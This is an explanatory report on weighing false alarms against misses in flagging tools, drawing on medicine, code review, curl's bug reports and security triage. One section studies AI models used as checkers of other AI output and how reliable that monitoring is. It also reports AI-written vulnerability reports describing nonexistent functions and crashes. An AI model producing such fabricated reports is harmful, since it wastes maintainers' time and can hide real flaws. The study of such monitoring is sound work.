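Many companies can't put a price on a miss, but they can calculate how much one would have to cost for the tool to be worth using. Compared with using no tool, the break-even ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false flag is the number of false flags divided by the number of true ones. For the message tool, this is 495 ÷ 90, so a miss must cost more than 5.5 times as much as a false flag. With noisy messages, the ratio is 12.4. To compare two versions of a tool, evaluators divide the extra false flags one version raises by the extra misses it avoids.

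The ratio also depends heavily on whom the flags help. For the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan, the ratio is about seven if every flagged patient with sepsis could have benefited, but about 37 if only those who hadn't received antibiotics in time could have.

People who can't put a number on how bad each error is can often say how many false alarms they would accept. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a doctor is willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one serious cancer. This implies that the doctor's cut-off is a 10% risk of serious cancer, and that the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

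Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that clinicians from several countries suggested cut-offs ranging from 5% to 40% for advanced surgery on ovarian tumours. A clinician who chose 5% would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while one who chose 40% would accept only 1.5.

If the range of thresholds is narrower, evaluators can average a tool's performance across it. Flores and colleagues did this for models of breast cancer risk, using the thresholds that experts commonly suggest for preventive drug treatment, from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind, scored worst when they averaged over all possible thresholds but best over the range that doctors might use.

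### AI models that check other AI work

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another's work before a person sees it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a checker behaves differently when it also receives a trace, a written account of the steps the first model claims to have taken. Five models checked restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, each with several requirements. Every request had one correct recommendation and one that broke a single requirement, and the checker always had a customer review that exposed the error.

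Chen and colleagues found that a detailed trace made a checker more suspicious, as they had thought it might, although a common worry is that it will make the checker too trusting. When the reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about, adding a detailed trace reduced misses from 1.4% to 0% but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%.

In 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the trace would prevent seven misses and add 105 false alarms. It therefore pays only if a miss costs more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. But a company whose AI gets half of its work wrong would probably stop using it. If 1% of the recommendations are flawed, the trace prevents 0.14 misses per 1,000 and adds about 208 false alarms. The break-even ratio is then about 1,500:

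break-even ratio = (rise in false positive rate ÷ fall in miss rate) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

Both ratios are very uncertain, because the 1.4% represents only about four misses in 285 judgments. Most of the increase in false alarms came from three open models. The two versions of Claude Opus changed much less, so choosing a different checker might help more than removing the trace. Labelling each review with its restaurant reduced false alarms in all five models. The study provides little evidence about errors that are hard to find. A detailed trace might help a checker catch more of these errors, or it might hide them.

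Passing low-confidence verdicts to a person would not have helped with the worst checker, because its confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

### Hidden cost judgements

Evaluators make a judgement about the cost of each error when they choose a measure, even if they never discuss it. Accuracy treats a miss and a false flag as equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing, it would treat wrongly imprisoning someone as no worse than wrongly releasing someone. Yet accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three 2024 research conferences they surveyed, where over half of the relevant papers used it.

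F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, is a poor way to choose a threshold because the weight it gives a miss depends on how good the tool is, while the cost of missing a dangerous charger does not. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that when a tool's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that gives the highest F1 is half of that F1. A tool whose best F1 is 0.8 reaches it at a threshold of 40%, which amounts to assuming that a miss costs 1.5 times as much as a false flag. For a tool whose best F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 10%, which amounts to assuming that a miss costs nine times as much.

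The message tool's F1 is highest, at 0.61, when it flags only the top two groups. The company would then miss 28 reports a week instead of 10 and, if a false flag costs $5, gain $6,840 less. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures, and F1 was the only one that neither rewards correct probabilities nor clearly focuses on either statistical performance or the costs of errors.

A minimum sensitivity, such as GitHub's floor on recall, can also imply an odd trade-off. In *Learning Burst-Aware Early Warning Models for Capacity Stress under AI Workload Surges*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) required their data-centre alarm to catch at least 90% of overloads because misses cost more than false alarms, but they didn't estimate either cost. Van Calster and colleagues object that decision theory gives no basis for such a requirement, since the threshold needed to meet it depends on specificity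 and the base rate. The message company could leave out the bottom group of flags if it required 87% sensitivity, but at 90% staff would have to open 300 more flags to find three more reports, or 99 false flags for each report. A floor is still a reasonable safeguard against a new version that misses far more than the old one.

A more serious objection is that some harms don't belong on one scale. A false flag may waste an employee's time, while a miss may injure a customer, and saving the employee time doesn't compensate the customer. Even people who face the same choice can weigh the harms differently. Flores and colleagues note that men considering prostate cancer treatment may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects are. Standard decision curves treat the benefit of a correct diagnosis as the same for all of them.

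Any threshold will produce some number of each error, so a company that refuses to compare the harms is still trading one against the other. It can report the two numbers separately, along with the ratio of harms that its threshold implies, so that people who disagree with the ratio can object to it.

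## How people respond to frequent false alarms

A flag helps only if someone acts on it, but evaluators usually count a case as caught once the tool has flagged it. When most flags are false, people may respond more slowly, ignore the flags or switch them off, and they then miss some of the real cases too.

Suppose the customer-message company is choosing between two versions of its tool. The first has 90% sensitivity but raises so many false flags that staff act on only 60% of the valid ones. The second has 75% sensitivity but raises so few false flags that staff act on 95% of the valid ones. Out of 100 real fault reports, staff deal with 54 using the first version (0.90 × 0.60) and 71 using the second (0.75 × 0.95). At $500 for each missed report, the first version costs the company about $8,600 more a week. Staff would deal with more reports using the first version only if they acted on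 more than 79% of its valid flags. A test on stored messages can't measure how often staff act on valid flags, because nobody has to respond to them.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had students do a simulated production task with a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how trustworthy the warnings were but kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions, compliance (the tendency to act when a warning appears) and reliance (the tendency to relax when there is none).

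Ideally, compliance would depend on a tool's precision, and reliance on the share of unflagged items that are harmless. The message tool's precision is only 15.4%, so staff should check each flag before acting on it. But 99.9% of the messages it leaves unflagged are harmless, so its false alarms don't justify reading those as well.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

People don't keep the two kinds of trust so separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if its reading left a safe range. Reading the gauge required mental arithmetic. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left the safe range in half of them.

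One group had no help, and the other three had an automated voice alarm. The students knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect. In the table, a higher detection score means the students were better at distinguishing failures from normal readings.

| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Detection score | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
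| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Students whose alarm was often false did worse at monitoring the gauge than students with no alarm. They responded to 93% of the true alarms, but apparently only after checking the gauge themselves, and they accepted 35% of the false ones. Even before any alarm sounded, their joystick control was worse than that of students with a perfect alarm, which suggests they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. Misses reduced only reliance, and students whose alarm missed problems responded to its rare alarms as quickly as students with a perfect alarm.

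Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are more harmful than misses. That is a fair reading of the gauge results, since both faulty alarms made 32 errors. However, the two groups' joystick errors did not differ significantly, and each group had only eight students. Other experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance, though only slightly.

The conclusion also applies only where people can catch what a tool misses. The students could always see the gauge, and they caught 95% of the failures that the miss-prone alarm missed. The company's staff can't do this because they never open the unflagged messages. On the other hand, 56% of the alarms in the false-alarm group were true. Many workplace tools have much lower precision, so people may trust them even less.

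### Overridden drug alerts

Much of the evidence from real workplaces concerns software that warns doctors about the drugs they prescribe. A doctor overrides an alert by dismissing it and continuing with the prescription. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts.

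These overrides, like the dismissed alerts at GitHub, are weak evidence of how many alerts were wrong. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. The doctors' most common reasons were monitoring the patient as recommended (33%) and adjusting the dose as recommended (27%), so in about 60% of overrides the doctor claimed to be following the alert's advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients, but in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient.

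A doctor may also override a correct alert because the patient has taken the drug safely before or because there is no better treatment. Other overrides are mistakes. To separate them, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review a sample of the patients' records, and the results vary widely:

| | Drug interactions, US primary care | Drugs that can harm the kidneys, outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 24,849 | 4,120 |
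| Overridden | 60% | 78% |
| Sampled overrides that reviewers considered appropriate | 68% | 29% |
| Implied share of all alerts wrongly overridden | 19% | 55% |

The first column comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* and the second from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. The last row is only approximate, because the first study sampled only the doctors who overrode the most alerts. Still, the override rates differ by 18 points, while the implied shares of wrong overrides differ almost threefold.

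Inappropriate alert overrides can harm patients. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm, and all five found more adverse drug events after such overrides.

### Is it fatigue?

Hospitals often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a sustained drop in people's response to valid alerts after they have received many alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations. One is overload, in which people receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

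One study analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, whose software had shown them almost 1.3 million reminders about matters such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Those who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted about 16% of them, compared with about 27% for the rest. Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

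These results fit the overload explanation, but they don't prove it. An ignored reminder can reappear at the next visit, so low acceptance may cause repeats as well as result from them. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of the effect expected from overload.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation to six newly introduced reminders, but they cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1% throughout, so it could hardly fall further.

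Researchers rarely say how they would recognise alert fatigue, so it is hard to settle how people respond to frequent false alarms. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition that specified what to measure. That review used the number of alerts, which measures people's exposure but not their response. Only three of the 22 reported whether overriding alerts was appropriate.

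Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other influences. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated this measure. By this definition, a 90% override rate isn't evidence of fatigue if doctors also overrode 90% of alerts in the first week, or if most of the overrides were right. The comparison between clinicians with many and few reminders isn't evidence of fatigue either, because it doesn't measure change over time.

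Whether doctors override alerts because they are tired of them or because they misjudge the danger affects what a hospital should do. In one study that Ray and colleagues discuss, inappropriate overrides were most common for drug-interaction alerts, although doctors overrode some other types more often. If doctors were simply tired of alerts, override rates should have been similar for every type. They may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions, in which case clearer warnings about severity might help more than fewer alerts.

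### Accepting wrong advice

The opposite failure is automation bias, in which people accept a tool's output despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

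The researchers planted errors in three of the six AI recommendations that half of the doctors received. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, these doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

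*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did measure unaided performance. 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI tool's answers with cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 correct ones.

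They also judged whether each source supported the tool's answer. The table shows how often they ended up with the right answer when they and the tool had initially disagreed and either they or the tool had been right.

| | At least one source seemed to support the tool | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, physician initially wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Tool wrong, physician initially right | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

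Sources that appeared to support the tool's answer helped physicians when the answer was right and misled them when it was wrong. The numbers in the second row are small. The sources also may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Each physician had to commit to an answer before seeing the tool's, which may have made them more resistant to bad advice than someone who consults a tool first.

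Wrong AI suggestions mislead less experienced people more often, but they also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

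The measured rate of automation bias was much lower in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice in 29. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it can't be compared directly with the mammogram results.

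All these experiments took place outside ordinary care, and most included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial with real patients, found no sign in doctors' notes that they had copied an AI model's assessments. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but comparing notes could easily miss an occasional wrong suggestion that a doctor accepted.

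### When people ignore a tool and when they defer to it

A person's response depends partly on how often they have seen the tool fail. Drug alerts interrupt doctors many times a day with warnings they already know about, so doctors learn to dismiss the alerts. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and the wrong ones came only after participants had gained some trust in the system.

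*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that junior staff and non-specialists more often agree with wrong outputs. Time pressure may worsen the consequences of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger.

Workplace rules can push people to accept an AI system's output or to dismiss it. Modi (2026) points out in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that following a recommendation may seem safer if disagreeing with it requires extra documentation. But if dismissing an alert takes one click and acting on it takes ten minutes, dismissing it is easier. A doctor might therefore ignore a valid drug alert and accept a false statement in an AI-written summary on the same afternoon.

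Reducing false alarms may make automation bias more likely. If 19 out of 20 flags are correct, staff have less reason to check each one carefully. They should still verify a flag before taking any action that is hard to undo.

### Reducing the number of alerts

Removing flags that are rarely right loses few real cases. In the cost example, the bottom group held 300 of the message tool's 585 flags but only three of its 90 real reports. If staff act on 80% of the real reports flagged, they deal with 72 a week. Without the bottom group, they would deal with as many if they acted on 83% of the remaining 87.

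Hospitals can start by reducing alerts that doctors have good reason to override. Poly and colleagues' review found that reviewers considered 63% to 100% of drug-allergy alert overrides appropriate, and a common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A hospital could use records of that tolerance to suppress the alert next time. Other unnecessary alerts come from design faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital-admission alert that appeared by accident when outpatient staff opened a patient's record.

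Well-targeted alerts can keep people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert about certain painkillers that appears only for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Doctors accepted it in 63% of 2,361 cases, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. But acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care, so even a targeted alert doesn't suit every department.

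Making alerts more accurate may not reduce fatigue if people still receive many of them. Modi cites a study in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate.

Automatic filters need testing on real emergencies as well as false alarms. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes an AI system for suppressing false alarms from patients monitored at home, which suppressed 82 of 98 simulated cases. All 98 were false alarms, so the result doesn't show how many real emergencies the system would hide. The sepsis simulations showed that muting repeated alerts carries a similar risk.

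### Ranking, explanations and screening teams

Ranking lets staff see the most likely cases first. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) generated alerts about treatment decisions that were unusual for a patient's condition, and 15 critical-care experts assessed 222 of them. The share they considered correct ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the most unusual decisions. The study shows that ranking can put better alerts at the top, but not that doctors respond better as a result. Hospitals have also tried sorting alerts into tiers by severity, which *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes as feasible in single-site studies.

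Explanations are a less reliable remedy, at least for automation bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them pictures of the basis for the advice didn't remove the harm. In other work it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that citations carry the same risk.

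A warning about the advice itself has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on the average rating three other AI models gave the advice. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

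The trial tested the two cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The lights may also work less well in practice, because models that easily spot planted errors may still give a green light to errors they would have made themselves.

A dedicated team can screen alerts before they reach other staff. Dixon and colleagues' experiment indirectly supports this approach, because false alarms also disrupted the students' other task, and screening would spare other staff that disruption. Suppose the company's screeners review all 585 flags, recognise 95% of the real reports and reject 90% of the false flags. They would pass on about 135 flags, of which 63% would be real reports. If other staff then acted on 95% of the real reports they received, the company would deal with 81 of its 100 real reports, compared with 54 when staff received every flag and acted on 60% of the real ones.

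But 85% of the flags the screeners see would still be false. If they came to recognise only 60% of the real reports, the company would deal with just 51, fewer than it did without screeners. The flags they passed on would have good precision whether or not this happened, so someone also has to check a sample of the flags they reject.

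## Who pays for a wrong flag and for a missed case

The customer-message company paid for both kinds of error itself, but in many organisations someone else pays for one of them. Suppose a benefits office spends $20 on each fraud accusation and loses $1,000 to each fraud it misses. By the threshold rule, it should accuse anyone with more than a 2% chance of being a fraudster. But if a wrongful accusation also costs the claimant $3,000, the cut-off rises to 75%. An office that counts only its own costs will therefore accuse many innocent people and still appear to save money.

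Besides who bears the cost of an error, it matters who notices it, how cheaply someone can check it, whether anyone can undo it and how often it recurs. The answers usually differ for false positives and misses. They also depend on which outcome counts as "positive":

| Tool | A positive means | Who pays for a false positive | Who pays for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | The change contains a bug | The programmer who checks the comment | People who use the software |
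| Security alert screener | The alert belongs to an attack | The analyst who investigates it | The organisation, and people whose data it holds |
| Benefit-fraud detector | The claim is fraudulent or needs investigating | The claimant | The public fund |
| Hiring filter | The applicant is suitable | The employer, who interviews the wrong person | The suitable applicant, who gets rejected |

In the last row, the person harmed most is a false negative. If the vendor defined a positive as "reject this applicant", the same person would be a false positive. A promise of few false positives therefore protects applicants under that definition, but employers under the one used in the table.

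### Comments on code

Programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a product, and AI tools now comment on the changes too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a change they were reviewing. Of those asked how they respond to AI comments, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid.

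A false comment takes some of the programmer's time, but someone who knows the code can often spot the mistake and dismiss the comment. Missed bugs aren't always harmful, because human reviewers or automated tests may still catch them, but a bug that they also miss can stay in the software for years.

Field studies usually report the share of comments that developers acted on. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) reports that developers at Google acted on about 40% of comments from a tool that flags violations of the company's written coding advice.

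As with GitHub's alerts about leaked passwords, neither figure measures precision, because developers can close a comment without fixing anything or ignore a correct one. The two tools also made different kinds of comments, so the rates don't show that Beko's tool was better.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI tools in 178 projects. The tools varied widely in how often their comments led to changes. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, included code and responded to a developer's request for a review. The last result may partly reflect the developers, since people who ask for a review are probably more willing to act on it.

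There is less evidence about time. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. This is a real saving only if the faster reviews still catch as many bugs, which the figure doesn't measure.

### The Linux kernel

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have argued about these costs in public. In March 2026 Roman Gushchin of Google announced Sashiko, which uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review proposed kernel changes. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) reported that it found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed. Every example contained a bug, so the test measured sensitivity but couldn't measure false alarms. From manual checks, Gushchin judged that the tool was rarely completely wrong but sometimes raised trivial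 points, and asked for a vetted set of correct changes to test it on.

Andrew Morton, who decides which memory-management changes go forward, wanted to accept a change only after its authors had resolved or convincingly refuted every question in Sashiko's review. In support, Morton counted 22 cases in which authors had agreed that their work needed changes and two in which they had disagreed. Lorenzo Stoakes, another memory-management maintainer, objected that counting the roughly ten cases with no reply yet, authors had agreed in only 22 of 35, or 63% (Stoakes, 2026). Stoakes also pointed out that a review counted as a success if just one of its comments was right, and estimated that about half of the individual comments were valid.

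These figures are compatible. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) analysed 204 reviews containing 466 comments, a little over two per review. If each comment independently has a 50% chance of being valid, a review with two comments has a 75% chance of containing at least one valid one. Morton's count measures how often a review helped, while Stoakes's estimate is closer to measuring the work of someone who has to answer every comment.

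A correct comment can also go to the wrong person. In 19% of the reviews, Sashiko raised problems that were already in the surrounding code, so the author of the change had to deal with bugs someone else had created. The analysis didn't check whether any of the comments were correct.

Stoakes was grateful for Sashiko and already used it, but didn't want it to block changes. A newcomer might rewrite good code several times to satisfy false comments, and maintainers would have to step in. Some comments were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they mattered. Stoakes also noted that Sashiko can keep producing comments indefinitely, while the number of people who can check them is limited.

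In May, maintainers still disagreed about how many of Sashiko's findings were false. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, estimated that 80–90% were false positives. Guenter Roeck replied that 80–90% of those he had seen were true, and that he trusted Sashiko's reviews significantly more than human ones. Both figures were rough impressions, and the two may have seen different kinds of code or had different ideas of what counts as false.

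As a trial, the developers of ext4, a Linux file system, first had Sashiko send its reviews only to the author of each change and the maintainer. According to Theodore Tso (2026), they found the false positive rate low enough and decided to have the reviews sent to their whole mailing list. Only a few people had to deal with false comments until the developers knew how common those comments were.

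### Vulnerability reports to curl

In code review, the programmer who gets a comment has at least proposed the change. The volunteers and staff who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data, have to deal with reports from strangers. Phones, cars and servers use curl, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations. A missed vulnerability could therefore harm a huge number of people who have never heard of curl.

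From April 2019, curl paid bug bounties to people who reported vulnerabilities. By late 2024 it had received 477 reports, and Stenberg's blog gives the average reward as $1,220. More than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, as people submitted AI-written reports about functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened.

Checking a vulnerability report took curl's security team much more time than a reporter needed to produce one. Each report occupied three or four team members for at least half an hour each, so 20 reports took at least 30 hours of their combined time. If only one of the 20 was real, all that work found one vulnerability. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl. A reporter could generate a report in minutes and, if one in 20 was real, would earn about $60 per report on average.

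Stenberg asked bug reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't work well because they could open new accounts, and public shaming didn't stop the reports either, according to the news site LWN. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the rewards would end on January 31. The program had rewarded 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

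The invented reports then almost disappeared. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, and reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Ending the rewards may have helped, but Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

Reports improved, but the work of assessing them did not shrink. For every 100 reports in 2025, at least 95 were not vulnerabilities. With twice as many reports and 15.5% precision, about 169 of 200 were not. The number of these invalid reports had risen by almost 80%, even though precision had more than tripled. Good reports also take longer to assess. Stenberg's slides for a talk in October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), give hours to days per report. They also quote an example from the security company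 Contrast Security, in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour checking each finding would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

In July curl temporarily stopped accepting vulnerability reports, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security scanning. In October about ten new reports arrived each day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly update. The project then decided to handle less serious reports in public so that more people could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. Too many reports therefore also put curl's users at slightly greater risk.

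Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects suggestions that curl ignore AI-written reports. He says that many of them are accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave users exposed.

The most recent figures depend heavily on what counts as positive. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts, which the table compares with earlier reports.

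| Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to late 2024 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

If only vulnerabilities count as true positives, the scan's precision was 11%, lower than in the years before AI-written reports became common. If any real problem in the code counts, precision was 91%. The curl team had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure. Both figures matter to curl because an ordinary bug is worth fixing but doesn't need an urgent investigation and a public security notice. Users had never run into many of the bugs.

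A reporter who checks findings before sending them takes over some of the maintainers' work. AISLE has people check its AI system's findings, and it reports that curl accepted 28 of the 29 it submitted in August. That figure is the vendor's own, though the same press release quotes Stenberg praising AISLE's "detailed and accurate findings".

### Security alerts

In a security operations centre, the first analyst to see an alert either closes it or sends it to a colleague for a fuller investigation. If the alert is harmless, the colleague wastes some time and then finds the mistake. But if the first analyst closes an alert about a real attack, probably nobody will look at it again, and the attacker can carry on.

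Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested AI agents on this decision in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave each agent 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before deciding. All the agents used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

Five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest, in which the agent made a few searches and gave an answer, performed best. The team then designed a new system. The table compares it with the simplest method, using counts calculated from the published rates.

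| | Simplest agent | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts missed | 91 of 225 (40.4%) | 7 of 225 (3.1%) |
| Harmless alerts sent to analysts | 1 of 1,022 | 12 of 1,022 |
| Share of all alerts sent to analysts | 10.8% | 18.4% |

The agents often treated a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when they found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made things worse, and in one design it corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

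In the new system, one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third makes the final choice. The system can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the investigation has been thorough enough. This rule accounts for the unequal harm done by a wrong flag and a missed case.

The test is weaker than the results suggest. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have outperformed the new system, missing five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. The study is therefore more useful for understanding how agents go wrong than for predicting how many attacks they would miss.

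Attack alerts were also far more common in the test than in practice. In the security centre from the base-rate discussion, only ten in 100,000 alerts (0.01%) corresponded to attacks. If the error rates stayed the same, the new system would catch about four more of those ten than the simplest agent. It would also send analysts about 1,080 more harmless alerts, or about 290 for each extra attack alert caught.

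That may still be worth the money. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. If reviewing an alert costs $40, 290 reviews cost $11,600. The reviews are worth that if closing the attack alert would lead to an average breach more than about once in 420 times. Most closed attack alerts probably don't lead to a breach, because many attacks fail and others set off several alerts.

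The centre would also need enough analysts to check the alerts passed on to them, because 100,000 alerts can arrive in a single day. At half an hour each, the alerts passed on by the new system would keep 74 analysts busy for eight hours, and those passed on by the simplest agent would occupy six or seven. If the centre has only 20 analysts, most of the new system's alerts will go unread, including some real ones.

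Reducing false alarms can also mean missing real attacks. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) studied alert filters that keep learning from new labels. In one setting, a cautious version reduced false alarms from 522 to 471 but missed two attack alerts that the original filter had caught. Avoiding about 25 false alarms for each missed attack alert is a poor trade if a miss costs thousands of times as much as a review. On another set of alerts, learning raised sensitivity from 36% to 40% but increased false alarms by 151%. The filter also lost 40% of the important alerts it had previously caught, while gaining different ones. An organisation that looked only at sensitivity would not notice that loss.

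### Accusing people of fraud

Unlike programmers and security analysts, who are paid to deal with false alarms or at least choose to, people wrongly accused by a government system have no choice. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. A positive was a finding that the claimant had committed fraud, and for almost two years MiDAS could issue one without anyone reviewing the case.

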